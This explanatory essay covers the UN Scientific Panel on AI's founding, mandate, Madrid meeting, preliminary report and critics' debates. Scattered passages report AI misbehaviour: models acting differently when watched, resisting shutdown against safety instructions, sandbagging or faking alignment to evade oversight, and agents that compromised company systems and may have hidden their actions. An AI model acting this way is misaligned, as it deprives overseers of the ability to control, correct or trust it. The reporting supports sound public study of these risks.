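# Expert and Press Commentary on the UN Scientific Panel on AI and Its Prospects

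## What the UN panel is and how it came to meet in Madrid

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence is a United Nations body of 40 experts who review research on AI and report to governments on its opportunities, risks and impacts, but who cannot regulate AI or tell states what to do about it. The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, created the Panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. They first met in person in Madrid on 22 April 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July. Their job is to give governments a common account of the evidence, even when those governments disagree over AI policy. Much of the commentary on the launch was about whether 40 people working through the UN could do this.

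### From an advisory body to a resolution

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a High-Level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of experts, to examine how countries might govern AI together. A year later, in *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board's Report 'a Crucial Milestone'*, Guterres recalled worries at the time about AI's immediate and long-term risks and about its power, which seemed to be concentrated in a small group of countries and companies. The advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a scientific panel and a dialogue open to every state, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel. The advisory body gave the Secretary-General policy advice and finished its work with that report, whereas the Panel is a standing body under the General Assembly that conducts scientific assessments.

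Governments took up both proposals in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation within a wider UN declaration, the Pact for the Future. Spain and Costa Rica then led the negotiations over the details, which produced resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted it by consensus, meaning that no state asked for a vote.

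One change between drafts bears on later arguments about scope. In the UN General Assembly's second revised draft, from June 2025, "non-military domain" described the commitments in the Compact. By 17 July, the fourth revision applied the limit to the Panel's own activities and expressly excluded AI for military purposes. The final resolution has the July wording.

### The mandate

The Panel's main task under Resolution 79/325 is to produce an annual summary report "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI. The resolution does not call for members to run experiments or test AI systems. Between annual reports, they may issue thematic briefs, shorter papers on a single issue, when they think one is necessary. The co-chairs may update the General Assembly on the Panel's progress up to twice a year and hear delegations' views. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They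 can form working groups as needed and consult outside experts informally.

The Assembly also wanted two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

Under the resolution, the annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel may, for example, report how often a type of safeguard fails, but it may not recommend that governments make that safeguard compulsory. This distinction is harder to maintain in a speech. When the co-chairs briefed the General Assembly on 19 June, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Ressa told delegates that the window to act was open and added, "That is what we are asking you to do." She named no measure,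 so she probably stayed within the rule, but a government that wants no new regulation might still take her words as advice.

The military exclusion has also caused some confusion, even for Guterres. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, he presented his list of candidates and took a question about the use of AI in Gaza. He replied that the weaponisation of AI was a major concern and that he hoped the Panel would help clarify which technologies existed and how people were using them. But the resolution does not allow the Panel to assess AI weapons, though it can study civilian technology that armies might also use.

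The Panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum created by the same resolution. Neither has any regulatory power. The Dialogue meets annually for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, and brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society to discuss AI. The Panel presents its annual report there, and the Dialogue's co-chairs write a summary of the discussion. In 2027 the co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. Those will feed into a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens later that year. A finding by the Panel could therefore eventually contribute to an agreed international text, but governments control every step after the Panel reports it. At the same review, the Assembly may decide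 whether to continue the terms of reference of the Panel and the Dialogue.

UN staff, known as the Secretariat, handle the Panel's logistics and administration and provide other support on request. Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, coordinates them, with people from his office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The UN says that the Secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

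### The comparison with the climate panel

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the UN body in which scientists assess published research on climate change in cycles of six to seven years. Governments help set the questions, review the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers. The idea of an "IPCC for AI" comes from the two bodies' shared purpose of giving all governments a single scientific reference. AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) described the new body in those terms eight days after its members were appointed.

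The Panel is set up quite differently from the IPCC. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Tony Oweke points out that the IPCC has a plenary of all its member states to settle its rules of procedure. The Panel has no plenary, so its members have to write their own rules. They also have to report every year. Oweke took part in the negotiations as a representative of the Group of 77 and China (G77), the bloc of 134 developing countries that bargains jointly at the UN.

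### The calendar

The Panel's main dates so far, with the next one already fixed, are these:

- 12 February 2026: the General Assembly appointed the 40 members by 117 votes to 2, for terms that run to 11 February 2029, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Guterres had put forward the names eight days earlier, after an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications.
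- 3 March: the members held their first meeting, by video, and elected Bengio and Ressa.
- 22 April: the Madrid meeting opened.
- 1 July: the co-chairs released the preliminary report in New York.
- 6–7 July: delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, by the count on the page for the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Panel presented its report on the first day.
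- 21 September: the Panel released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The press release was the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).
- 3–4 May 2027: the second Global Dialogue will meet in New York, with the Panel's next annual report before it.

The report was called "preliminary" because the plan had changed. The UN had promised in its FAQ that the first annual report would come out in July 2026. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that February to July was too short a time for a comprehensive assessment, so the members had decided on a preliminary one and the first annual report would follow in 2027. Guterres likewise called the document a "downpayment" at the July launch, in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent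 Scientific Panel* (2026). Any judgment of the Panel based on its record up to December 2026 therefore leaves out the annual report, the main thing the Assembly ordered.

### The opening in Madrid

Spain led the negotiations alongside Costa Rica and made a voluntary contribution of €3 million in 2025 to support the UN's AI governance initiatives, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026), the country's digital ministry. On the day the Assembly appointed the members, Spain's representative offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting.

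The meeting opened in the Congress of Deputies, the lower house of Spain's parliament. The Speaker, Francina Armengol, and Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez took part. The foreign and digital ministers attended and Guterres joined by video link, according to La Moncloa's *Pedro Sánchez calls for a "responsible, humanist" artificial intelligence* (2026), an account from the prime minister's office. The meeting was also a working retreat, at which the members settled the structure and scope of their first report.

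Sánchez used the occasion to argue that a handful of companies are setting the course for AI, rather than parliaments, elected governments or the market (*Speech by the President of the Government of Spain*, 2026). By his figures, five firms, all from one country, hold almost 60% of the market for generative AI, and that country has 74% of the world's computing capacity for AI, against about 5% for the European Union. He also said that private investors in the United States put $286 billion into AI in 2025, 14 times as much as in Europe and 23 times as much as in China. He called the result "silent colonialism" and the formation of an oligarchy.

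He wanted the same rules for everyone, worked out at the UN. He noted that the steam engine brought child labour along with industry, and that it took unions, scientists, businesses and legislatures to turn the industrial revolution into general prosperity. He added that governments and scientists had worked together to limit nuclear power. He thought AI should be handled the same way, but conceded that regulation would struggle without the backing of companies and researchers.

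The figures are good evidence that AI is concentrated, but weaker evidence about who decides what AI is for. Sánchez connected the two by asserting, without defending it, that "technology is power". He also called spending on protection against AI's dangers "minuscule" without giving a figure. Ten weeks later, the preliminary report also addressed concentration. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026) gave the report's headline number as two countries holding roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, whereas Sánchez had singled out one country. The two numbers may not measure quite the same thing, but both support his complaint that most states buy this technology and have little say over it.

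Sánchez ended his speech by describing a study that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, had published with OpenAI. In their internal reasoning, the models referred to the humans monitoring them as "watchers", and they behaved differently when they knew they were being observed. "We are not going to be 'watchers'", Sánchez told the meeting. He then wished the members luck, since the future of the species was at stake, and added, "No pressure." The "watchers" line is clear as a call to governments, but it describes the Panel's role almost backwards. Resolution 79/325 created the Panel to watch, in the sense of gathering and weighing evidence, leaving states to act on it.

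### What Guterres wants from the Panel

By then, Guterres had spent weeks explaining what he expected of the Panel. His most quoted line is from the February press conference, where he said it would help the world separate "fact from fakes, and science from slop". The idea is that governments negotiate badly when each arrives with its own version of the facts. He expanded on this on 3 March, telling the members that their work should move decision-makers from competing claims to shared facts, and from shared facts to workable solutions (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). He also said that the Panel was in a race against time and that its mandate was intentionally broad, running from the most advanced systems to effects that societies and economies already feel.

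A second hope concerned inequality between states. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres promised that the Panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. A free report that reaches every government on the same morning helps somewhat by giving them the same information, above all for countries with no AI research institute of their own. But countries still need engineers, computing power and bargaining weight to do much with that information. Guterres seemed to accept this in July, when he announced that he would present separate proposals on helping countries build capacity.

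He went further at an AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February, where he said that the Panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality". That aim is hard to reconcile with the Panel's mandate to synthesise existing research. The Panel can report whether methods for controlling AI work, and perhaps point out gaps, but making them work is up to engineers and those who pay or require them to do it.

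### The questions commentators raised

Some of the launch commentary appeared before the Madrid meeting. The online magazine Fair Observer published its article on 11 April, eleven days before the opening, and *Putting humans at the centre*, by Lennon and Mohamed, previewed the meeting for the UN's news service. These writers had the resolution, the list of members and Guterres's speeches, but no findings from the Panel, so their judgements were forecasts, which are easier to check now, months later.

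The Panel's working groups cover topics as varied as agriculture, child safety and labour economics, and critics asked whether such a broad brief left room for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks. Others doubted the Panel's capacity. Oweke wrote that it was "a tall order" for forty scattered experts who meet mostly online and have little experience of the UN to devise their own procedures while producing a credible report every year.

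Oweke also asked whether the Panel could stay independent of governments, the UN's competing agencies and the companies that fund much AI research. Ressa told the General Assembly that this was the central question, and said the members had felt the pull of both governments and industry but had resisted it. The Panel has no binding power, so its influence depends on governments choosing to use what it writes. The United States, which has most of the computing power according to Sánchez's figures, had voted against appointing the Panel's members.

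## The charge that the panel overlooks artificial general intelligence

Shortly before the Madrid meeting, *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026), an opinion article in Fair Observer, criticized the Panel for studying the wrong thing. It compared AI to a street parade with Guterres as drum major but no grand marshal to deal with artificial general intelligence (AGI). The article urged the UN to follow a separate group, the High-Level Expert Panel on AGI (the AGI Panel), which had already reported on the subject. Failing that, it argued, Guterres should at least rebuild his own panel around AGI.

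### The case for putting AGI first

The author bases the charge on the claim that AGI is fundamentally different from the AI people use now. The author expects AGI to solve problems that are new to it, rewrite its own code and then pursue goals outside human control. By comparison, the author sees worries about ordinary AI as similar to the Y2K scare, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 arrived, and says "we'll get past it".

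The author also thinks AGI is close, and cites as evidence the $650 billion that big technology companies are putting into it and the number of prominent people who warn that the risk is real and urgent. The list includes Bill Gates, Demis Hassabis, Stuart Russell, Bengio, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton. On this account, early forms of AGI already exist and advanced ones will probably follow within a few years. They could threaten civilisation if nobody regulates them.

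The author thought the Panel was not built for any of this. Its mandate seemed too broad and its structure vague, and the author doubted that it could stay neutral or that anyone would act on its reports. The author compared it to an abacus facing a threat that runs on the most advanced chips, and called it "unaware of the power of AGI under its feet". Under the fallback plan, Guterres would make AGI the Panel's main focus, send the AGI Panel's report to all parties and ask Bengio, "the only AGI expert on his panel", to start a working group. He would also push for an emergency session of the General Assembly.

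The article's spending figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gave the same figure in its preliminary report, about $650 billion a year in early 2026, for capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. If the article's number comes from there, it covers everything these companies build, including what they need to serve existing customers, and only part of it will go toward training more general systems.

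The first two steps are also in tension. If AGI is a leap away from present AI, it is odd for early forms to exist already. If they do exist, there is no sharp line between AGI and current systems, and a panel that studies the most capable current systems is already studying early forms of AGI. The AGI Panel's own chair, Jerome Glenn, seems to take the gradual view. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), a set of slides from May, divides AGI into three stages. The first, "early AGI", covers systems that equal or surpass human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks.

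The author was also wrong about who could carry out the fallback plan. The General Assembly created the Panel, resolution 79/325 fixes its scope, and the members set up their own working groups. Guterres could circulate a report or support a special session, but he could not order the Panel to concentrate on AGI. Bengio did not need Guterres to give him a role, because the members had elected him co-chair more than five weeks before the article came out, which the author does not mention.

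### The AGI Panel and its report

The AGI Panel answers to the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a nonprofit that former Assembly presidents founded in 1992. It is not a UN body, although The Millennium Project, the futures research group that Glenn directs, has called it the "UN High-Level AGI Expert Panel". In *Governance of the transition to AGI*, the blogger dw2 (2025) likened the Council to Britain's House of Lords, where former members of the Commons often show more wisdom than they did in their old jobs. Unlike the Lords, which can amend legislation, the Council can only pass on advice.

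The campaign for an Assembly session on AGI is older than the AGI Panel. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* (2024) covered an open letter with 230 signatories that The Millennium Project and two partner organisations sent to the incoming Assembly president in September 2024. In a declaration the same year, the Council asked for an expert panel on AGI. Its nine members included Glenn; Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds AI safety work; and Lan Xue, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance.

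Bengio, who co-chairs the Panel accused of knowing nothing about AGI, was also a member and had signed the report that the author wanted Guterres to circulate.

The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced that report on 28 May 2025. In its Spanish edition, UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)*, the members describe AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human performance in most cognitive tasks, though they concede that no definition has universal support. They argue that most of today's risks come from people misusing AI, while AGI could form and carry out harmful plans by itself, faster than people could recognise them and respond.

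They give six reasons to act now:

- The effects of AGI may be irreversible, with no way back to reliable human oversight.
- AGI could help states and other groups build weapons of mass destruction, and swarms of autonomous weapons under its control might amount to a new kind.
- It could launch or assist cyberattacks on power grids, banks and hospitals.
- It could concentrate wealth and power in a few countries or companies, and rivalry over it could end in war.
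- It could develop goals of its own and seek power over people in order to reach them.
- The world could lose enormous benefits, in medicine and in the fight against poverty for example, by managing the transition badly.

The case for urgency is that AGI could arrive this decade, as all nine members think, and international rules take years to negotiate, so governments would have to start before they know whether they need the rules. This argument is more careful than the one in Fair Observer because it requires only that AGI be possible by 2030, not likely within a few years, provided the harm would be grave and hard to undo. One objection is that rules for a technology nobody has seen may fit it badly. The members accept that the uncertainty makes risks and benefits hard to predict, so they propose a broad framework with protocols that governments can adjust.

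The AGI Panel members want the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI to discuss four proposals. A global observatory would track progress towards AGI and give states early warning. An international system would certify AGI as safe and trustworthy. A framework convention, meaning a treaty that sets shared goals and leaves details for later, would define levels of risk and "red lines" for development. A study would examine whether a UN agency for AGI is feasible, perhaps on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Fair Observer author's summary leaves out the convention, turns the feasibility study into an agency and calls the special session an emergency one. The AGI Panel members are partly responsible for this, since their conclusion also refers to a dedicated agency.

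The session has been slow in coming. *Mini Trip Report* (Glenn, 2025) describes talks with Council members in New York in September 2025 about carrying out the recommendations, and plans to brief UN member states. Glenn and Mariana Todorova, another AGI Panel member, also raised AGI with Annalena Baerbock, then the newly elected Assembly president. In May 2026 Glenn was still setting out the case to the Council.

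### Which proposals a scientific panel could pursue

The observatory comes closest to what the Panel does. The Panel's members can follow published research, report on it every year and issue a thematic brief when something urgent happens. But an observatory would presumably need more than published research. According to the preliminary report, only AI developers have a full view of their own systems, and government experts mostly receive whatever test data those developers choose to share. The Panel has no power to make developers share more.

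The AGI Panel's members wanted the observatory to draw on the Scientific Panel's expertise, and wrote that it would support that panel's work. The AGI Panel therefore did not offer the choice between the two bodies that Fair Observer presents.

The Panel cannot certify AI systems, because a certifier examines a particular system and passes or fails it, while the Panel's job is to synthesise existing research. Its members can report on whether the tests behind a certificate would be any good, and their assessment in July was not encouraging. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests. They may also detect that they are being tested and underperform, or an operator could instruct them to. A certificate based on such tests could give false comfort, which is useful for governments to know before they set up a scheme.

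A convention with red lines is a matter for governments. The Panel could describe what systems at a given level of capability can do, but the non-prescriptive rule prevents it from choosing the level at which countries should require a licence. It could also help with a feasibility study by comparing how existing institutions manage dangerous technologies, as long as it did not conclude that the UN should create a new one. The members came close to that limit in the preliminary report, where they called a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option".

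Only the Assembly can call a special session. But Bengio and Ressa may address the Assembly up to twice a year, so they can present the evidence on advanced AI to every government without waiting for a special session.

The resolution bars the Panel from addressing one part of the AGI Panel's case. The preliminary report leaves out swarms of autonomous weapons because they are military AI. The members also treat the malicious use of chemical and biological technology as outside their mandate where it concerns the military. If advanced AI turns out to be most dangerous in military use, governments will need another source of scientific advice on it.

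### Is Bengio the only AGI expert?

None of the 40 members' short biographies on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page mentions AGI, not even Bengio's, so the claim depends on what counts as expertise. If expertise means work on making advanced AI safe, at least two other members have it. Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta, leads work on the democratic governance of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, and on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Qinghua Lu, of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, contributes to national and international AI safety efforts. Others work on subjects less directly related to AGI. For example, Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist at Salesforce, specialises in AI agents.

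The author's point about proportions was stronger. The same page lists specialists in children's rights, digital health, linguistics, quantum computing and space radiation. Short biographies can't cover everything a person knows, but people who work mainly on controlling very capable AI are clearly a small minority. That would matter a lot if each member wrote only about their own field and all the fields got equal space.

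The working groups reflect this spread. According to UN Transcripts, Bengio told the General Assembly in June that the Panel as a whole had picked their seven themes based on what was most pressing for policy. One group covers the science of AI and where it may be heading, and another covers loss of control, cybersecurity and the environment. Members ranked the groups they wanted to join, and all of them could attend every group's meetings and read its drafts. The Panel did not create the working group on AGI that the author requested, but members could still write about the subject.

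### What the preliminary report has on advanced AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used "artificial general intelligence" once in its July report, in a sentence about how the meaning of "AI" has shifted. The panel did not define AGI or estimate when it might arrive. Anyone who searched the report for the term would conclude that the Fair Observer article was right.

The rest of the report, however, shows that the panel has noticed AI becoming more general. It tracks capabilities through benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, though critics have questioned how much such scores prove. On Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The report also reproduces an index that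 combines about 40 benchmarks on one scale. The best models gained 8.1 points a year on it before April 2024 and 15.3 since.

The members also addressed the idea behind the article's line about AGI rewriting its own code. AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code. On a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents beat human researchers when a task took up to two hours and did worse when it took eight. The members called such results a floor because models had since improved. Some forecasters expect this use of AI to speed up the development of more capable AI. The members thought that would make loss of control more likely, since it is harder to control systems that might eventually outsmart people. This is much of the AGI Panel's argument, without the term AGI. The members also listed self-improving agents and an exponential acceleration of the technology as long-term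 possibilities, but gave no dates for either.

The members even cite an economic model of full automation, a scenario close to what people usually mean by AGI. In the model, output grows roughly tenfold while real wages fall sharply. Labour's share of income, now around 60%, falls towards zero once machines do more than about 80% of tasks. The members present this alongside much more modest forecasts and do not say which they believe.

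They wrote that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Existing oversight does not reliably catch a model that hides its abilities or only pretends to share its developers' aims. The members warned that the gap between capabilities and the means of managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The central warning, according to the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with capabilities. Le Poidevin opened the Reuters article by saying there is no guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

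The panel seems well aware of the danger, but a minister who wants to know how likely AI is to match human researchers within five years will not find an estimate in the report, or even a range of expert estimates. The need for agreement may partly explain this. Ressa told the Assembly that 40 scientists have to "build toward the center" and that delegates should read the result as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Forecasts of AGI are about as contested as anything in the field, so a consensus document is unlikely to include a bold one, though it could still have described the disagreement.

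### The brief on loss of control

In July the members drew up an open-ended list of subjects for their thematic briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The list did not include loss of control, but they made that the subject of their first brief because of an incident that summer.

Between May and July, AI agents in cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI compromised parts of the company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the page for *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's members drew on both companies' disclosures, an independent investigation by the AI evaluator METR, and wider research.

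The panel's members defined loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Bengio said researchers had long warned of three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The members offered two readings of the incident. The simpler one is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked and safeguards are falling behind capabilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can give agents goals of their own, and that such agents may knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

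The members separated what the incident showed from what might happen with more capable agents. They did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might come, but they also did not take that uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. They noted that people stopped the agents this time, which does not show that people could stop more capable ones. They reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, without recommending any.

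One incident is little evidence of how often such things happen. It does, however, weaken the Fair Observer article's first premise, that AGI is a distinct kind of thing that needs a separate body, because people could ask why these agents were hard to control without first deciding whether they counted as AGI. It also strengthens the article's case for urgency, since some of the behaviour the article attributed to AGI has appeared in existing systems.

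Lu, one of the safety specialists on the members' page, spoke for the brief alongside Bengio. She said that incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as practiced in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, offer a starting point but may not be enough as agents become more capable.

### The opposite complaint

The Fair Observer author feared that the Panel would neglect advanced AI, but researchers at Umeå University in Sweden thought it had given the subject too much prominence. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, written a week after the Panel's report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that the report emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk, and treated the harms and inequalities that existing systems cause much less thoroughly. They noticed that these priorities matched the research interests of some of the Panel's most prominent members. They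 did not question anyone's integrity, but they objected that the Panel had not explained how it ranked its topics, so readers could not tell whether the order reflected a considered judgement or simply who had taken part.

The claim of thin treatment is hard to reconcile with the contents. Only two of the eight main evidence sections are mostly about capabilities and control. Others cover concentration of power, neglected languages, disinformation and human rights. The members report an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes. They describe machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". They also recount the death of a 14-year-old boy after a chatbot drew him into a fantasy relationship. The risk section of the executive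 summary begins with harms like these before turning to possible catastrophes.

These cases also weaken the Fair Observer author's comparison with Y2K. People will not simply get past a child's death, and governments need evidence on present harms whether or not AGI is near.

The Umeå researchers have a stronger case about emphasis. Advancing capabilities come first among the eight sections, the Panel's website puts safeguards at the centre, and the press followed that emphasis. In June, Bengio explained who chose the working groups and what general test they used, but not why one finding became the headline over another. Tucker and colleagues asked for a published method for selecting priorities, which would help both sets of critics. Someone who thinks AGI deserves more space could then challenge the reasons for the selection rather than the number of pages.

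The dispute sharpened after the September brief. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the agents had done what their developers built them to do. They wrote that harmful shortcuts follow when an agent has a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules. They attributed the failure to secure design, oversight and corporate conduct, and argued that the Panel had shifted the blame from the company to the model by calling it misalignment. They also objected to language that attributes motives to software, such as a passage in which agents "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward for the good of the group. The Panel had noted that words like "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but the three researchers thought it had not kept to that.

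Some of this is persuasive. The Panel's own reading of the incident is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked, which is a failure by employees. As the three researchers point out, legal liability also gives governments a reason to act that does not depend on a contested theory of catastrophe. According to the brief, some experts find human extinction plausible and others think it highly unlikely.

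But a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care would have to know what training methods are likely to produce, and the brief supplies that sort of evidence. The three acknowledge that the Panel discussed liability, but they would need to answer its point that some losses might be too large for a single firm to cover. Compensation also would not help much if the harm could not be undone.

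India raised a different concern, asking for equal attention to AI's opportunities. The preliminary report covers some of these, from eye screening for more than 600,000 people in India to laboratories that gather data on new materials over ten times faster. But only one of its eight evidence sections is mainly about making AI useful, and the Panel chose a warning as its central message. A government that sees AI chiefly as a means of development could fairly ask for more on its benefits.

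### How much of the AGI criticism holds

In the author's defence, some of the launch publicity pointed towards everyday AI. In April UN News (2026) spoke to Mennatallah El-Assady, a Panel member at ETH Zurich, about "augmented intelligence", which means using AI to extend what people can do instead of replacing them. In February Guterres had called for "less hype, less fear", as AFP reported, which may have sounded complacent to someone worried about extinction. But in the same speech he said he wanted human control of AI to become a technical reality. Given that statement and Bengio's role as co-chair, the Panel already seemed unlikely in April to neglect artificial general intelligence. By July the charge was wrong about the Panel's subject matter, except for the missing definition and forecasts.

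The criticism is stronger as a point about institutions. The Panel cannot inspect a company's unreleased models, certify a system, license its development or look into military uses. If AGI is as near and as dangerous as the author believes, governments will need a body that can do those things, and a yearly synthesis of research cannot replace one. The proposed changes would not have given the Panel those powers. A working group on AGI might have produced a definition and a range of forecasts, which the members could still add to the 2027 report, but it would have had the same powers as the seven existing groups.

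## Whether forty part-time experts can assess AI every year

Synthesising research is a more modest job than inspecting companies' models, but it is still a lot of work for 40 people with other jobs. According to the United Nations, Bengio is also a professor at the Université de Montréal and co-president of LawZero, an AI safety organisation, and Ressa co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler. The UN does not pay the members. Several commentators doubted that the members would have enough time, or the UN enough money, to produce a serious assessment every year.

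### Why the task looked too big

Oweke gave the fullest account of the problem on 10 June, three weeks before the preliminary report came out. He said that the members lacked procedures because governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency".

At the IPCC and at IPBES, the intergovernmental platform that assesses research on biodiversity, the plenary sets rules on conflicts of interest, the preparation and approval of reports, decision-making and the roles of the experts. A small leadership group called a bureau applies them. On the Panel, the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to both set the rules and apply them.

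Oweke thought the Panel's scientific credibility would depend on rigorous methods for choosing evidence and reviewing drafts. If members work out their methods while writing, a government that dislikes a finding can more easily blame the method. But he saw an advantage in the resolution's vagueness, which left members free to choose how they work and the form of their reports.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, worried more about money. Its article *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) points out that the UN depends on its member states for funding, above all the United States. Reports cost money to produce even when their authors are unpaid. Experts in the global South may already be short of resources in their regular jobs, so they could find it hardest to take part, and the quality of the research would suffer. AEI also thought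 that consensus-based international bodies are badly suited to a fast-changing technology.

Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) had made some of the same points a month earlier. The London think tank noted that the Secretariat would apparently rely on voluntary contributions, making its long-term funding uncertain, and asked whether such institutions could raise the alarm about a looming AI catastrophe.

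The lack of pay is probably not decisive. The IPCC's authors are volunteers too, and they produce assessments that governments take seriously. But they have years, rather than one, to fit the work around their jobs.

### What longer cycles buy

By Oweke's figures, an assessment cycle takes three years at IPBES, six to seven at the IPCC and one at the Panel. Some of the extra time goes on politics, and Oweke writes that government approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. But the longer cycles also allow extensive review of the drafts. Reviewers can catch a misread study or neglected research before publication, and governments can raise objections while the authors still have time to answer them.

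The Panel saves time by skipping government approval. According to a UN transcript, Bengio said at the July launch that people who had watched the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary had advised the Panel's members to keep the science separate from the policy. That advice explains why governments do not edit the text, but it does not justify skipping review by other scientists, which is the part of the IPCC's long cycle that the Panel most needs a substitute for.

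Taking longer would not work for AI. In the preliminary report, the members cite a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, a six-year cycle would span ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase. The trend may not last that long, but an assessment on the IPCC's timetable would still describe systems that most people had stopped using. Ressa made a similar point the day her own report came out, saying that its figures ran through May and "that already feels like a while ago".

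While governments were still negotiating the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) suggested a compromise. Each working group would write a report and then an update six months later, and the annual report would draw on them. The groups would publish their approved work as preliminary drafts so that outside researchers could find mistakes in time to keep them out of the annual report. But with seven groups, this would mean 14 documents a year, and it is hard to imagine the same 40 people writing them all.

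### How the members wrote the first report

The members had 120 days between their first meeting, on 3 March, and the publication of the preliminary report on 1 July. When the Madrid meeting opened, they had 70 days left. Ressa said the writing took "about a month and a half". Over the whole period, the members met in person once, for three days, and online more than 60 times, or about once every two days.

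On 19 June the co-chairs explained to the General Assembly how they had organised the work. According to UN Transcripts, the members had split into seven working groups:

- the science of AI, its recent advances and where it may be heading
- uses of AI in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy, including jobs, productivity and development
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
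- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance, capacity-building and reliability

Members chose their groups by ranking them. If each person joined only one, the groups had fewer than six members on average. That is a small team to review the research on AI in health alone, and the second group also had to cover education, agriculture and the rest of science.

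A volunteer facilitator in each group kept the work on schedule, circulated drafts and raised problems at a weekly meeting of the whole Panel. Facilitators had no extra say over the content, and someone else from the group often presented its work.

The editorial group was formed later, out of discussions in Madrid. It had at least one volunteer from each working group and met weekly to make urgent editorial decisions, keep the groups in touch and pick up tasks nobody had taken on. Any member could attend. Bengio said most members ended up with two or three meetings a week, with reading and drafting to do in between. Ressa, who admitted to "moments of hair-tearing frustration", added that any member could challenge the wording or add evidence, which was one reason the drafting took so long.

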